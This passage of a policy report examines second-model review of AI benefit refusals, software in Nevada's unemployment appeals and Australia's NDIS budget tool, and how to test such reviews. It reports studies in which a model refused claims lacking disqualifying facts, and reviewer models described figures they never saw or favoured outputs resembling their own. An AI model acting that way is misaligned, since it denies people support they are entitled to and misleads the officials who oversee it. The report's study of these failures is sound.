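Reviewers can also overrate work that resembles their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others, without an answer key. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a more capable Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine markers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled theirs, even after the team allowed for differences in accuracy. A second model that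 reviews the first one's reasons for refusing Ms A may therefore rate them as stronger than they are.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) has the most direct comparison between using a second model and running the same one again. The test material was 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors in total. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a strong model from another developer found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strong outside model did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could have been chance. The mixed pair's advantage may therefore have come from the outside model's skill as a reviewer rather than from using two different models. A cheap outside model did no better than the original model in a fresh session.

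Song's figures call for some caution because an automatic procedure matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and the original output of the same-model reviews no longer exists. The main comparison also used one of the more favourable combinations of runs, and even then the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. Only about 30% of the faults that reviewers reported matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real. In an agency, an official would have to read another file for each false report.

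Reviewing models are particularly weak on long documents. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 research manuscripts and checked that a reader could detect each one from the rest of the manuscript. Two models that reviewed the manuscripts found 12.1% of the errors. A short instruction to check numbers and claims against each other raised this to 22.2%. Without that instruction, neither model found any error in which a sentence reversed the direction of a result, for example by stating that accuracy fell when a table showed that it rose. The change from "cannot walk 50 metres" to "can walk 50 metres" is an error of the same kind. When the models received only the text of a manuscript, half of their reviews described figures they had not seen.

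Both models were much weaker than the best ones available in 2026, which would probably find more mistakes. The result is still relevant to agencies that must keep claimants' files on their own computers, since they may be using models of about this strength. It also shows that a general request to review a case can produce a fluent report based on very little checking.

### When the decisive document is missing

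In the experiments described so far, the reviewer had all the information it needed to find the mistake. In the first version of Ms A's case it would not, because the specialist's letter never reached her file. Another claimant, Mr B, could have an identical file but no serious limitation, and never have seen a specialist about one. A model would receive the same input for both claimants, so it could grant Ms A's claim only if it would also grant Mr B's. A more accurate model, a model from another developer or a panel of nine models would have the same problem, because the file does not contain the fact that distinguishes the two claimants.

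In the worked example, suppose 30 of the 100 wrong refusals are due to missing documents. The second model can then catch at most 70, unless it grants claims without evidence. If it catches 67% of the mistakes in complete files, it catches 47 of the 100.

A model can still help if the file itself shows the gap, for example when Ms A's claim form names a specialist whose report is missing. It should then flag the file as incomplete rather than grant or refuse the claim.

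Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested whether AI systems respond in this way to unemployment claims. Working with Colorado's labour department, they wrote 250 questions about the state's unemployment law, most of them descriptions of a claim. They deliberately left legally decisive facts out of 56% of the questions. They gave four widely available AI systems the statutes and the state's guidance for officials. On complete cases, the systems gave the right answer 84% to 90% of the time. When decisive facts were missing, they withheld a decision only 15% of the time on average. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused the claim in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a fact that disqualified the claimant.

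A simple instruction to hold back when information was missing raised GPT 5.2's accuracy on incomplete cases from 30% to 90%, but lowered it on complete cases from 85% to 68%, because the model now held back even when it had enough to decide. The team then divided the work into three steps. One prompt listed everything the law required, another compared each item with the facts of the case, and a third reviewed that comparison and determined whether any important gap remained. This method was right 89% of the time on both complete and incomplete cases.

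The three-step method ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had held back in only 8% of the incomplete cases when it answered directly. For this type of error, a precise task made far more difference than switching to another developer's model probably would. An agency that asks a second model whether it agrees with the refusal will probably miss Ms A's letter. The agency is less likely to miss it if it asks the model to list each legal requirement, the document that supports the finding on it, and any document that the file mentions but does not contain.

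The method has limits that matter for appeals. The team removed facts entirely from invented cases, but real files are more often vague or contradictory. The method also treats a stated fact as established unless another stated fact contradicts it. If the second model receives only the first model's summary, which states that Ms A can walk 50 metres, it will tick that item on the list and find nothing missing, so it has to read the letter itself.

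### When models share a reading of the law

Two models can have every document, read each sentence correctly and still refuse the same people because they interpret a legal term in the same narrow way. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in a test based on Polish disability assessments. Assessment boards must decide whether a person needs constant or long-term care or help because of a very limited ability to live independently. The regulations link that ability to meeting one's "basic life needs", a term they leave the boards to interpret.

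The team gave fictional descriptions of people with autism, ADHD or similar conditions to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models. Each expert judged ten cases. On average, the psychologists found that 5.4 of the ten people needed such help and the physicians 3.7, although both groups rated general functioning similarly. The models' average was 3.6.

The explanations suggest a reason for the difference. Most psychologists counted communication and social contact among a person's basic needs. The explanations from most physicians and most models dealt mainly with eating, dressing, washing and moving about. Only two of the seven models mentioned psychological or social needs, mostly as a means of asking for food or staying safe. One model included communication in its definition but did not grant help any more often.

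The study is small, it does not establish which reading of the Polish rules is correct, and the models received no guidance on how to interpret the term. But if a court held that the psychologists were right, a second model would probably have confirmed many of the wrong refusals, with a coherent explanation each time. Using a second model from a different developer would give little protection, because the seven models in the study came from five developers. The agency can reduce this risk by giving the second model the correct interpretation in writing, but only after somebody has noticed that the usual one is wrong.

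Neither the Polish nor the Colorado experiment measured how many of one model's wrong refusals another model would reverse. The correlations come from factual claims, school and university questions and short passages, so they may not hold for benefit files. The correlation between two models' mistakes on those files could be lower if most mistakes come from misreading long but clear documents, since the models may misread different parts. It could be higher because both models would work from the same incomplete file and the same agency guidance.

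### Where a second model is worth having

The strongest argument for second-model review is that it can check every refusal, including those nobody appeals. In the earlier example of an agency with 100,000 refusals a year, about 17,750 were wrong and appeals corrected some 3,500 of these. A second model that read every refusal and caught only 40% of the mistakes would find about 7,100, twice as many as appeals corrected. It would help people who are too ill to appeal or who did not understand the letter, without requiring them to do anything. If it also questioned one in ten of the correct refusals, officials would have to look at about 8,200 more files. That is substantial extra work, but nearly half the files they opened would still contain a mistake.

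Running a second model is cheap, and most of the expense will be the officials' time. Chen paid about $111 in model fees for the 67-model measurement. That included more than 22,000 answers to the mathematics problems alone, so each answer cost at most half a cent. A benefit file is much longer than a mathematics problem, but even at a hundred times that price, a review would cost at most 50 cents.

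A second reading is well suited to catching random slips, such as a skipped page or a misread number, that a model makes on one attempt but not the next. In Song's results, three reviews of the same material by the same model found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 planted errors. Most of the 37 were also among the 56, but 8 were new, bringing the combined total to 64. Rerunning the original model will therefore correct some mistaken refusals, but it cannot be expected to correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

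A more accurate reviewer helps more, and more dependably. In the worked example, a reviewer with a 5% error rate caught 71 of 100 mistakes at a correlation of 0.36, while one with a 10% error rate caught 58. An agency that cannot afford to run its best model on every claim may still be able to run it on refusals, where a mistake leaves someone without support. If it can afford that model for every claim, it should use it for the first decision, because a claimant is better off with a correct decision than with a successful review. The remaining mistakes will then be those of the agency's best model, and a weaker second model is poorly suited to finding them.

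## Two appeal systems that involve software: Nevada and Australia's disability scheme

Second-model review usually takes place before anyone appeals. Two governments have chosen to use software at other points. In Nevada, a model drafts the ruling after an appeal hearing. In Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), an assessment tool and a fixed method will determine each person's budget. The agency that runs the scheme says the appeals tribunal will not be able to choose a different amount.

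### Nevada: a model drafts the ruling

Nevadans who disagree with a decision on unemployment benefit can appeal to a referee, a state employee who hears both sides and then issues a written ruling. Reviewing the hearing and writing the ruling took three hours on average in 2024, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The state's employment department had begun working with Google the year before to shorten this. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* and Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* describe the resulting process:

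1. The referee holds the hearing by video, and the department produces a transcript.
2. A Google system receives the transcript and the documents in the case. It searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, and passes what it finds to a language model (a technique called retrieval-augmented generation).
3. The model drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim.
4. A referee checks the draft. If the referee agrees, they sign and issue it. If not, they revise it, and the department investigates why the model reached a different result.

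Officials approved the contract in August 2024, but the launch took much longer than they expected. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in 2026 that the tool was still some weeks from use. By then, the department had spent $1.1 million of a planned $2.6 million. In tests on old appeals, the model had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and had not used all the documents in a case. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said it had fixed both problems.

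The contract requires 90% of the model's rulings to be correct, as judged by state employees. Up to 100 of every 1,000 drafts could therefore be wrong, and the claimants' protection depends on how many of those the referees notice. If 100 are wrong and the referees correct 80, the final error rate is 2%, which may well be lower than when they worked alone. If they change the outcome in only 20 of the 1,000 cases, at least 80 wrong rulings go out. The department could therefore learn a lot from the share of drafts whose outcome the referees change. It should also test the model separately on appeals that ought to succeed, because if claimants had lost 80% of the old appeals, a model that rejected every appeal would score 80%.

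### Where the time saving comes from

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants at these hearings, told Gizmodo that the state would save time only "if the review is very cursory". Whether Shah is right depends on how long the case is and how long the referee's check takes. The department has given different figures for the check. In 2025 its head of information technology, Carl Stanfield, told Route Fifty that the model took two minutes and the referee another three to five. A spokesperson later told the Nevada Independent that the check could take 10 to 30 minutes.

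In an average case, even the longest of these checks leaves a time saving of about 80%. If the model takes five minutes and the referee 30, the ruling is ready in 35 minutes instead of three hours. But Shah's argument is sound for very simple cases. Stanfield said that such a ruling might take 15 minutes to write, so with a ten-minute check the model saves five minutes at most, and a 30-minute check makes the process slower.

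The objection is also fair when applied to a check of three to five minutes in a complicated case. Some hearings last five hours. In five minutes a referee can read a short draft but cannot compare it with the transcript of such a hearing. Stanfield answered that referees do not need to, because they took part in the hearing and know what to look for. That is a good answer for one kind of mistake. If a claimant testified that she had complained to her manager before resigning, and the draft states that she never complained, the referee will probably notice.

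A referee's memory of the hearing is much less help in catching the two faults that the department found in its tests. The model can find law that a referee "may never have seen before", which Stanfield presented as an advantage, but a referee who does not know the law would find it hard to confirm within minutes that it is the right one. A draft that ignores an exhibit can still read well, so the referee may not notice the omission. Referees would be more likely to catch these faults if they had to open each provision the draft cites and tick off every document in the case.

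The process also makes it easier to agree than to disagree. A referee who accepts the draft just signs it, while one who rejects it has to rewrite it and prompts an investigation. These investigations help the department find where the model fails, but a busy referee may sign a doubtful draft. Asking referees to record their own conclusion before they open the draft would reduce this risk and take very little time, since they have just heard the case.

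Mistakes of fact matter most here because the courts are unlikely to correct them. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot replace the referee's view of the facts with its own. If the model produces a false statement of fact and the referee signs the ruling, the claimant may be unable to get it overturned.

The most impressive results date from before the launch. *Transforming Public Service*, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's entry for a 2025 technology award, claims that the tool cut the time to a decision by up to 75% and significantly improved consistency, but it gives no measurement of consistency. The tool was not yet in use in early 2026, so the 75% presumably comes from tests or estimates. The tool was also not responsible for clearing the state's backlog of appeals, most of which was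 gone by September 2024.

Claimants do not have to consent to the use of the model. Dina Neal, a state senator who plans to reintroduce a bill on AI oversight, objects that the state is giving a company a role in claimants' cases without their knowledge. Stating in each ruling that software wrote the first draft would meet part of that objection.

### Australia: how the new budgets will work

The NDIS pays for support such as personal care, equipment and help getting out into the community. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). At present, software helps staff of the National Disability Insurance Agency draft and cost a plan, which they can amend before approving it.

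The new planning model was due to start in mid-2026, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) gives a start date of 1 April 2027. Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, described the model from an internal staff briefing. An assessor holds a guided conversation with the participant and uses a questionnaire to record their personal circumstances and surroundings. People with more complex needs, such as changes to their home, may have further assessments. The assessor checks the information with the participant and enters it into I-CAN, a tool that Australian disability services have used for 20 years. A method set out in the scheme's rules then turns the assessed needs into a total budget.

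An official still approves the plan, but can only accept the assessment or request another. A director told staff at the briefing that the budget was "not a recommendation".

The agency denies that this is an automated system, because trained assessors carry out the interviews. Brennan and colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute reply that human involvement makes a system less automated only if the person has real power over the outcome. They are right about the official who signs, who lacks that power. The assessor has some power, because what they write down determines the budget, but they exercise it before anyone knows the amount.

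### How an appeal returns to the tool

The formal right to appeal is unchanged. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's January 2026 fact sheet, *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)*, participants can still request an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The tribunal "stands in the shoes" of the original decision-maker and has the same powers.

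Under the current model, an official can decide which supports to fund, so the tribunal can amend the plan directly. Under the new model, the official cannot choose the amount, so the tribunal cannot either. A manager told staff at the briefing that, according to the agency's legal advice, the tribunal could order another assessment, which the agency would have to conduct. So if Ms A persuaded the tribunal that her budget was too low, the same agency would reassess her using the same tool.

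The two official accounts differ slightly on what happens next. At the briefing, staff heard that the tribunal would send the plan back to the agency. The fact sheet states that the tribunal can "arrange" a replacement assessment, in whole or in part, which suggests that it could keep the case open and decide it after the new assessment. Ms A would then not have to start again if the second assessment was also wrong. In either case, the tool and the method would produce the figure.

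The fact sheet lists the questions that a reviewer can consider. They include whether the assessment captured the person's needs, whether the official applied the budget rules correctly, and how the person may use and manage the money. What an appeal could achieve for Ms A would depend on what had gone wrong:

| Problem | What the tribunal could do | Likely effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor recorded that she can walk 50 metres, when she cannot | Arrange a replacement for that part of the assessment | Should rise, if the corrected entry affects the calculation |
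| The official applied the budget rules wrongly | Apply them correctly | Changes to the correct amount |
| The assessment does not properly capture a condition that keeps her in bed three days a week | Arrange another assessment with the same tool | May not change |
| The rules provide too little for someone with her needs | Apply the same rules | None |

A replacement assessment, like a fresh run of the same model, can correct a slip but will tend to repeat any mistake that comes from the tool or the budget method. But a different assessor might get Ms A to say more about her bad days.

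A senior manager said at the briefing that staff would not be required to consider independent medical evidence when they developed plans. Ms A could use her specialist's letter to convince the tribunal that the assessment was wrong, and the next assessor might still be free to disregard the letter. It is unclear from the fact sheet whether the tribunal's findings bind the new assessment, and the manager who explained the legal advice admitted that the agency still had to work out how it would carry out such orders.

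An appeal is also risky, because a replacement assessment can reduce a participant's assessed needs as well as increase them. Someone struggling on a budget that is slightly too small may decide not to appeal. Replacing only the disputed part of the assessment would limit the risk, so participants should know that they can ask for this.

The manager told staff that a participant who thought the assessment was wrong could ask for a reassessment of the plan before any internal review. That route now looks narrower, because the law passed in August 2026 lets participants request an unscheduled reassessment only after a significant and lasting change in their capacity or circumstances. Ms A's needs have not changed, so she would probably have to go straight to internal review. The law does help people who qualify, because a request counts as refused if the agency has not decided it within 90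 days, and a refusal can be reviewed.

### The arguments for and against a fixed method

The government argues that the change would make the system simpler and more consistent. According to the fact sheet, the agency has no standard way of collecting information about people's needs, which leads to inconsistent decisions and more disputes. The agency adds that participants will no longer have to spend time and money gathering medical evidence. These benefits are substantial, because when reports and appeals influence a plan, someone who can pay for a specialist and a lawyer may get more than someone with the same needs who cannot. A published method would also let participants check the calculation.

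However, a consistent method can repeat the same error across many cases. Brennan and colleagues cite reports that nobody has tested the tool on people with various types of disability. If it underestimates the needs of people with a certain form of autism, for instance, it will do so for nearly all of them, and replacement assessments will not reveal the problem. At the moment, the tribunal can correct such cases one at a time. According to Lyons, people brought 7,132 new cases against the agency in the year to June 2025, 76% more than in the year before, and the agency's decision changed in 73% of cases. This figure shows how often people currently get a different result by going to the tribunal, not how often the agency makes mistakes.

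Keeping budgets consistent does not require such tight limits on the tribunal. If it could depart from the method in exceptional cases, almost everyone's budget would still follow the method, because the 7,132 new cases amount to less than 1% of participants. The government could reply that a power to award more money would attract more appeals, and the recent increase makes that a reasonable worry. A narrow test for exceptional cases would partly address it.

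Parliament has accepted that a fixed method sometimes needs a person's judgement. One of the August amendments lets the agency's chief executive reduce a new budget when the participant has received compensation. The department's summary of the amendments mentions no equivalent power to raise a budget that the method has set too low.

### What the Act of August 2026 allows software to decide

The new law, passed on 19 August 2026 (NDIS, 2026), also authorises the agency to automate some decisions. People with Disability Australia, an advocacy organisation, had asked Parliament to ban automated decision-making altogether in a paper on proposed amendments, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The government's summary of the final changes includes no such ban and no other amendment on automation, so the best guide to the provisions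 is the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), written a few weeks earlier.

The agency can automate decisions under four sections of the scheme's main Act from the start. Three concern payments, where the agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day and already relies heavily on software. The fourth concerns the contents of plans under the old model, where the agency intends to use software to sort supports into groups.

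Under these sections, software may exercise a discretion or make an evaluative judgement, but only by following a written procedure. The chief executive must specify circumstances that a computer can detect objectively and in which the answer will always be the same. An official must decide every other case. The memorandum's example is a claim for equipment that costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the participant's plan. Software could approve such a claim, and would refer a claim that failed any of these conditions to an official. This example answers part of the criticism by Brennan and colleagues, who had noted that every example in the original memorandum was a rejection, but the law does not limit automation to approvals.

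The sections that govern the new budgets are not on the list. The minister can add them later by an instrument that Parliament can reject, but according to the memorandum, the agency has more work to do before anyone decides whether to add them. The limits on the tribunal therefore come from the new planning model, not from the automation provisions. The memorandum states that software which only assists an official needs no authorisation under these provisions. If the agency classes I-CAN and the budget calculation as assistance, Ms A could receive an amount that no official was able to change, without the notice and published procedure that the law requires for automated decisions.

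Only the chief executive can use the special power to substitute a new decision for an automated one, and the law forbids delegating that power to staff. The government presents this as a way to keep responsibility at the most senior level. Brennan and colleagues predict a bottleneck, and the volume of claims supports their prediction. If software wrongly rejected one claim in 10,000, the chief executive would have about 66 cases to consider every day. They also point out that the chief executive has no duty to consider a request.

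The ordinary appeal routes reduce this problem. Brennan and colleagues feared that internal review might be blocked, because the law treats the software's decisions as the chief executive's own and normally bars people from reviewing decisions they were involved in. The provisions described in the memorandum let the chief executive review these decisions as an exception, and preserve existing rights to internal review and to the tribunal. The problem is most serious for automated actions that carry no right of review, where a participant can only complain and hope that the chief executive steps in.

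The agency must publish a list of the provisions it has automated. When software will make evaluative judgements, the agency must also publish the proposed procedure at least seven days in advance, under a change described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). A week gives advocates little time to find a rule that conflicts with the statute, though they can keep examining the procedure after it takes effect. If a decision already requires a notice, the notice must state that software made the decision, but leaving this out does not invalidate the decision. The annual report must describe the kinds of automated action that the chief executive found to be wrong, but not how many there were, so the public may not learn how common the mistakes are.

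An independent reviewer must examine the changes in 2029, including their effect on rights to review and appeal. By then the new planning model should have been running for about two years. From the first day, the agency should record the figures the reviewer will need: how many replacement assessments the tribunal orders, how many of them raise a budget and how many lower one, and how many people return to the tribunal afterwards.

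### What a persuaded reviewer can do

In Nevada, the software drafts a decision after the live hearing. A referee who finds the claimant credible can discard the draft and grant the benefit. The main danger is that the referee will not review the draft closely enough. The department can reduce this risk without changing the law by allowing more time for difficult cases and measuring how often referees change the draft's outcome.

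In the Australian scheme, a tribunal member could study the file closely and accept everything Ms A said, but still be unable to set her budget. The smallest useful change to the rules would be to make the tribunal's findings binding on the next assessment, so that an assessor could not again record that she can walk 50 metres. This would leave the budget method unchanged and would not help people whose needs the tool fails to capture or the method underfunds. For them, the tribunal would need the power to set the amount itself.

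## Setting up and testing a review by a second model

The power to change a decision matters as much for a second model as for a tribunal. How much of that power an agency can give a model depends first on the law.

### What the law lets a second model decide

France has the most direct rule. Article 47 of its data protection act, as printed in a French Senate document (Sénat, 2022), lets agencies make some individual decisions by software alone, but no decision on an administrative appeal may rest solely on automated processing. The text does not distinguish between outcomes, so it seems to rule out automatically granting an appeal as well as automatically refusing one. A model could still reread refusals before anyone appeals, or prepare the file for the official who decides the appeal.

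Ms A's claim would need an official from the start. The Défenseur des droits' *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by France's public rights ombudsman, lists the conditions for a fully automated decision, one of which is that it uses no sensitive data, such as health data. The ombudsman also asks whether the French rule needs clarifying after the SCHUFA judgment. Under the reasoning in that judgment, a second model's recommendation could itself count as a decision if officials almost always follow it.

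AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 of the EU's GDPR as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions, with listed exceptions. When the exception is a contract or the person's consent, Article 22 itself guarantees human intervention. Public agencies usually rely on a different exception, a law that authorises the automated decision. That law must contain suitable safeguards, so the agency has to check it for the claimant's exact rights.

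The European Commission has proposed a more permissive Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change. The Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that member states were still negotiating the package in late May 2026. The existing article applies until an amendment takes effect.

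The UK has already loosened its version of Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it on 5 February 2026, without retroactive effect. As the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the law has moved from a general prohibition to a system of safeguards. The agency must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it, even if a second model reviewed it. The Act does not prevent an agency from sending a complaint to a model first, but the claimant must still be able to get a person to intervene.

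British law is stricter about health data. Software alone can make a significant decision based on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A disability agency would normally need both legal authority and a substantial public interest.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the version current in April 2024, sorts federal systems into four impact levels by the seriousness of the decision. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The directive covers any system that "assists or replaces" an official's judgement, so it would cover a second model that only makes recommendations. Agencies must tell people how to challenge a decision,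 but the directive doesn't specify who should decide the challenge. Officials planned to publish a revised version in late spring 2025, according to GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a government wiki page, so a Canadian agency should check the current text.

### What the second model reads

The best time for the review is after the first model has refused a claim but before the agency sends the refusal letter. Claimants then don't have to appeal against refusals that the review corrects. If the review takes place after the letter is sent, the time limit for appealing may run out while the claimant waits for the result.

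The agency must decide whether to show the second model the first result. Checking finished work can be easier than doing it afresh, but models overrate reasoning that resembles their own. The agency can get the benefits of both approaches by running the model twice, first with only the file, to reach its own conclusion, and then with the refusal, to look for faults in the reasons. If the first run reaches a different conclusion or the second finds a fault, the case goes to an official. The extra run doubles the model fees, which are small, and may produce more false alarms, so the agency should test whether it finds enough extra mistakes to justify them.

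The second model needs the original documents to find a misreading, even though the first model's summary would take less computation to process. To help the second model catch errors in a long file, the agency can ask about each legal requirement separately and have the model quote the sentence it relies on, with the page number. An ordinary program can then check that the quotation appears in the file. In Ms A's case, an official would see "cannot walk 50 metres" next to a finding that she can.

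Neither precaution helps if her specialist's letter is missing, so she should have a chance to add evidence before the review. The agency could send her a list of the documents it holds and ask what is missing. This delays the decision, and some people will be too ill to answer, so the review should go ahead after a short period even without a reply. Magesh and colleagues suggest using software to spot missing information earlier, while people are applying. That would save the claimant a round of letters, but they have not yet tested it.

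### Who supplies it and what it may do

The agency should choose the second model by its measured accuracy and errors on real files, whoever developed it. But the first model's supplier should not write the second model's instructions or run the test, because it has a commercial interest in few reversals.

The contract needs to allow outside testing. The Canadian directive requires departments that use proprietary software to keep every released version, and to retain the right to test it and let external parties audit it. Appeals require the old versions because a tribunal may hear a case a year after the decision, when the supplier has replaced the model. The agency should also repeat the test before it accepts an update. According to the Défenseur des droits, France's Constitutional Council held that an agency cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without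 the agency's control and approval, and a supplier's unannounced update raises a similar concern.

The last choice, and the most important for claimants, is whether the second model can confirm refusals or can only grant claims and refer them to an official. Confirmation has little value for an honest applicant with a good case. It gives her a second discouraging result and can make an error shared by both models look better founded. If the second model can only grant or refer, a refusal in which it finds no fault goes out with the usual appeal rights. The letter should not present that result as a second opinion, and the official who hears a later appeal should not see it.

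Whether the second model may grant a claim without an official depends on the rule being applied. It could safely correct a payment that the first model added up wrongly, if a simple program confirms the sum. A claim based on exceptional circumstances needs judgement and should go to an official. Automatic grants put claimants as well as public money at risk, because the agency may later demand repayment of a benefit it granted by mistake.

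### Planting errors before launch

An agency can test the review on old cases before any claimant depends on it. The agency needs files for which the right decision is known, for example because two experienced officials have each decided them from the original documents and reached the same result. The testers plant errors of all four kinds in copies of these files.

| Source of error | What the testers do | What counts as a catch |
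|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing facts | Remove the specialist's letter, but leave the specialist's name on the claim form | The model reports that the letter is missing |
| A misread file | Change "cannot walk 50 metres" to "can walk 50 metres" in the first decision's reasons | The model finds the original sentence and grants or refers the claim |
| A rule that differs from the law | Make the first decision require a disability that has already lasted twelve months | The model finds the conflict with the statute |
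| A lawful rule that does not fit | Add evidence of an exceptional circumstance that the statute lets officials consider | The model refers the case to an official |

In some files, the testers should remove every trace of the missing letter. If the model grants many of these claims, it is granting them without evidence, and its apparent success on other files may have the same cause.

Planted errors may be easier for the second model to catch than the mistakes it shares with the first, because a tester who changes a sentence does not know which sentences the second model tends to misread. The agency should therefore also run the first model normally on files from people who are entitled to the benefit, and collect the mistakes it makes. If it wrongly refuses 10% of them, 1,000 files will supply about 100 real mistakes. The agency can then run the second model on all 1,000 files to measure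 its error rate and the correlation between the two models' errors, and put these figures into the shared-error formula.

The test also needs correct refusals, to measure how often the second model wrongly reverses or questions them. Without these, a model that questioned every refusal would score 100%. If the second model wrongly questions 10% of 400 correct refusals, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way.

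### How many errors to plant

For a catch rate c measured on n planted errors, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(c(1−c) ÷ n)

If the second model catches 60% of 200 planted errors, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), or about 7 percentage points. The true catch rate for errors of this type is therefore probably between 53% and 67%, and a smaller sample would give a wider range.

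| Planted errors | Margin at a catch rate of 60% |
|---|---|
| 25 | 19 points |
| 50 | 14 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 200 | 7 points |
| 800 | 3 points |

If the agency divides 200 errors equally among the four kinds, it has only 50 of each, and a measured catch rate of 60% for misread files could reflect a true rate of anywhere from 46% to 74%. To get a 7-point margin for every kind, it needs 800 errors in total. Comparisons between groups of claimants also need large samples. If the model catches 60 of 100 errors in files written in English and 50 of 100 in translated files, the margin on that 10-point difference is about 14 points, so the agency can't tell from the test whether translation makes the review worse. An agency that can't run a large test for every group should test the groups where it has most reason to expect trouble, such as people with rare conditions.

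A single overall catch rate can mislead even with a large sample, because it depends on the mix of errors. A model might catch 30% of factual errors, 80% of misread files, 10% of wrong rules and 40% of cases that a rule does not fit. In a test with equal numbers of each, it would catch 40% overall. At an agency where 20% of wrong refusals come from factual errors, 15% from misread files, 60% from an outdated rule and 5% from rules that do not fit the case, it would catch only 26%. The agency can estimate its real mix from the random audit of refusals.

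### A published trial to copy

A test on old files shows what the second model finds, but not whether it helps officials make better decisions. The Colorado trial by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford shows how to measure that kind of effect. It tested the question-drafting tool, not appeals or second-model review, but much of its design would apply to those too.

The team sampled 200 old claims from people who had resigned from their jobs, choosing them to cover different groups of claimants. Each claim went to four of eight officials, two working with the software and two without. The officials switched conditions weekly, so the team could compare each official's work with and without the software. The officials produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared drafts for the same claim in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them.

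All eight officials called the software useful, and half thought it saved time. But the average time per draft fell by only four seconds, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers showed no clear preference for the drafts written with its help. If the department had only surveyed users, the software would have looked much better.

If the team had compared the software's results only with past work, it could also have credited the software with an improvement that had other causes. The reviewers tended to prefer the model's own drafts to the original questions, but they also preferred what the trial's officials wrote without the software, by 56% to 26% in 105 comparisons with the originals. These officials may have been better than average, or may have taken more care because they had more time and knew somebody would check their work.

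The software's one encouraging result came from two officials who reported that it often helped them find new topics. The reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. This result rests on 96 comparisons, and the team grouped these two officials by their own answers, so it is better treated as a reason for another trial than as proof that software helps weaker officials.

To test a second model in the same way, an agency could give officials a random set of refusals, half with the model's comments and half without, and allow the same time for each. If officials find as many mistakes without the comments, the comments add nothing, although the model may still be useful for choosing which files officials open. The agency should follow these cases to a final decision. The Colorado trial measured the quality of questions and left the effect on delays and appeals to later research.

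### Checking for contradictions after launch

Once the review is running, nobody knows the right answer to most cases. Gorbett and colleagues devised a check that can find some shared errors anyway:

1. Write a claim and its opposite, so that exactly one of them is true. For Ms A, these could be "The specialist wrote that she can walk 50 metres without severe pain" and "The specialist did not write that she can walk 50 metres without severe pain".
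2. Put each claim separately to both models.
3. Count the pairs for which both models accept both claims.

A model that accepts two contradictory claims must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept both claims in the same pair, they share an error, and the agency knows this without opening the letter. The number of such pairs is the minimum number of false claims that both models accept.

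Gorbett and colleagues give an example with 100 pairs. Both models accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of these they also accept the true one. The check finds those six. It misses the other four, where both models reject the true claim, because their answers are consistent and look exactly like correct agreement. The check also misses a pair if one model contradicts itself while the other is consistently wrong.

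The models in the experiment tended to answer yes, which made contradictions common and the check look very effective. After the team corrected for this, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. It finds least when models are consistent, because consistent answers can still be wrong. So although a high number of contradictions proves that there is a problem, finding none is not evidence that the review is safe.

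The pairs also need careful wording. If Ms A can walk 50 metres on good days but not on bad ones, "she can walk 50 metres" and "she cannot walk 50 metres" could both be true, and the check would record an error if the models accepted both. The check also will not reveal a missing letter or a narrow reading of the statute that both models apply consistently.

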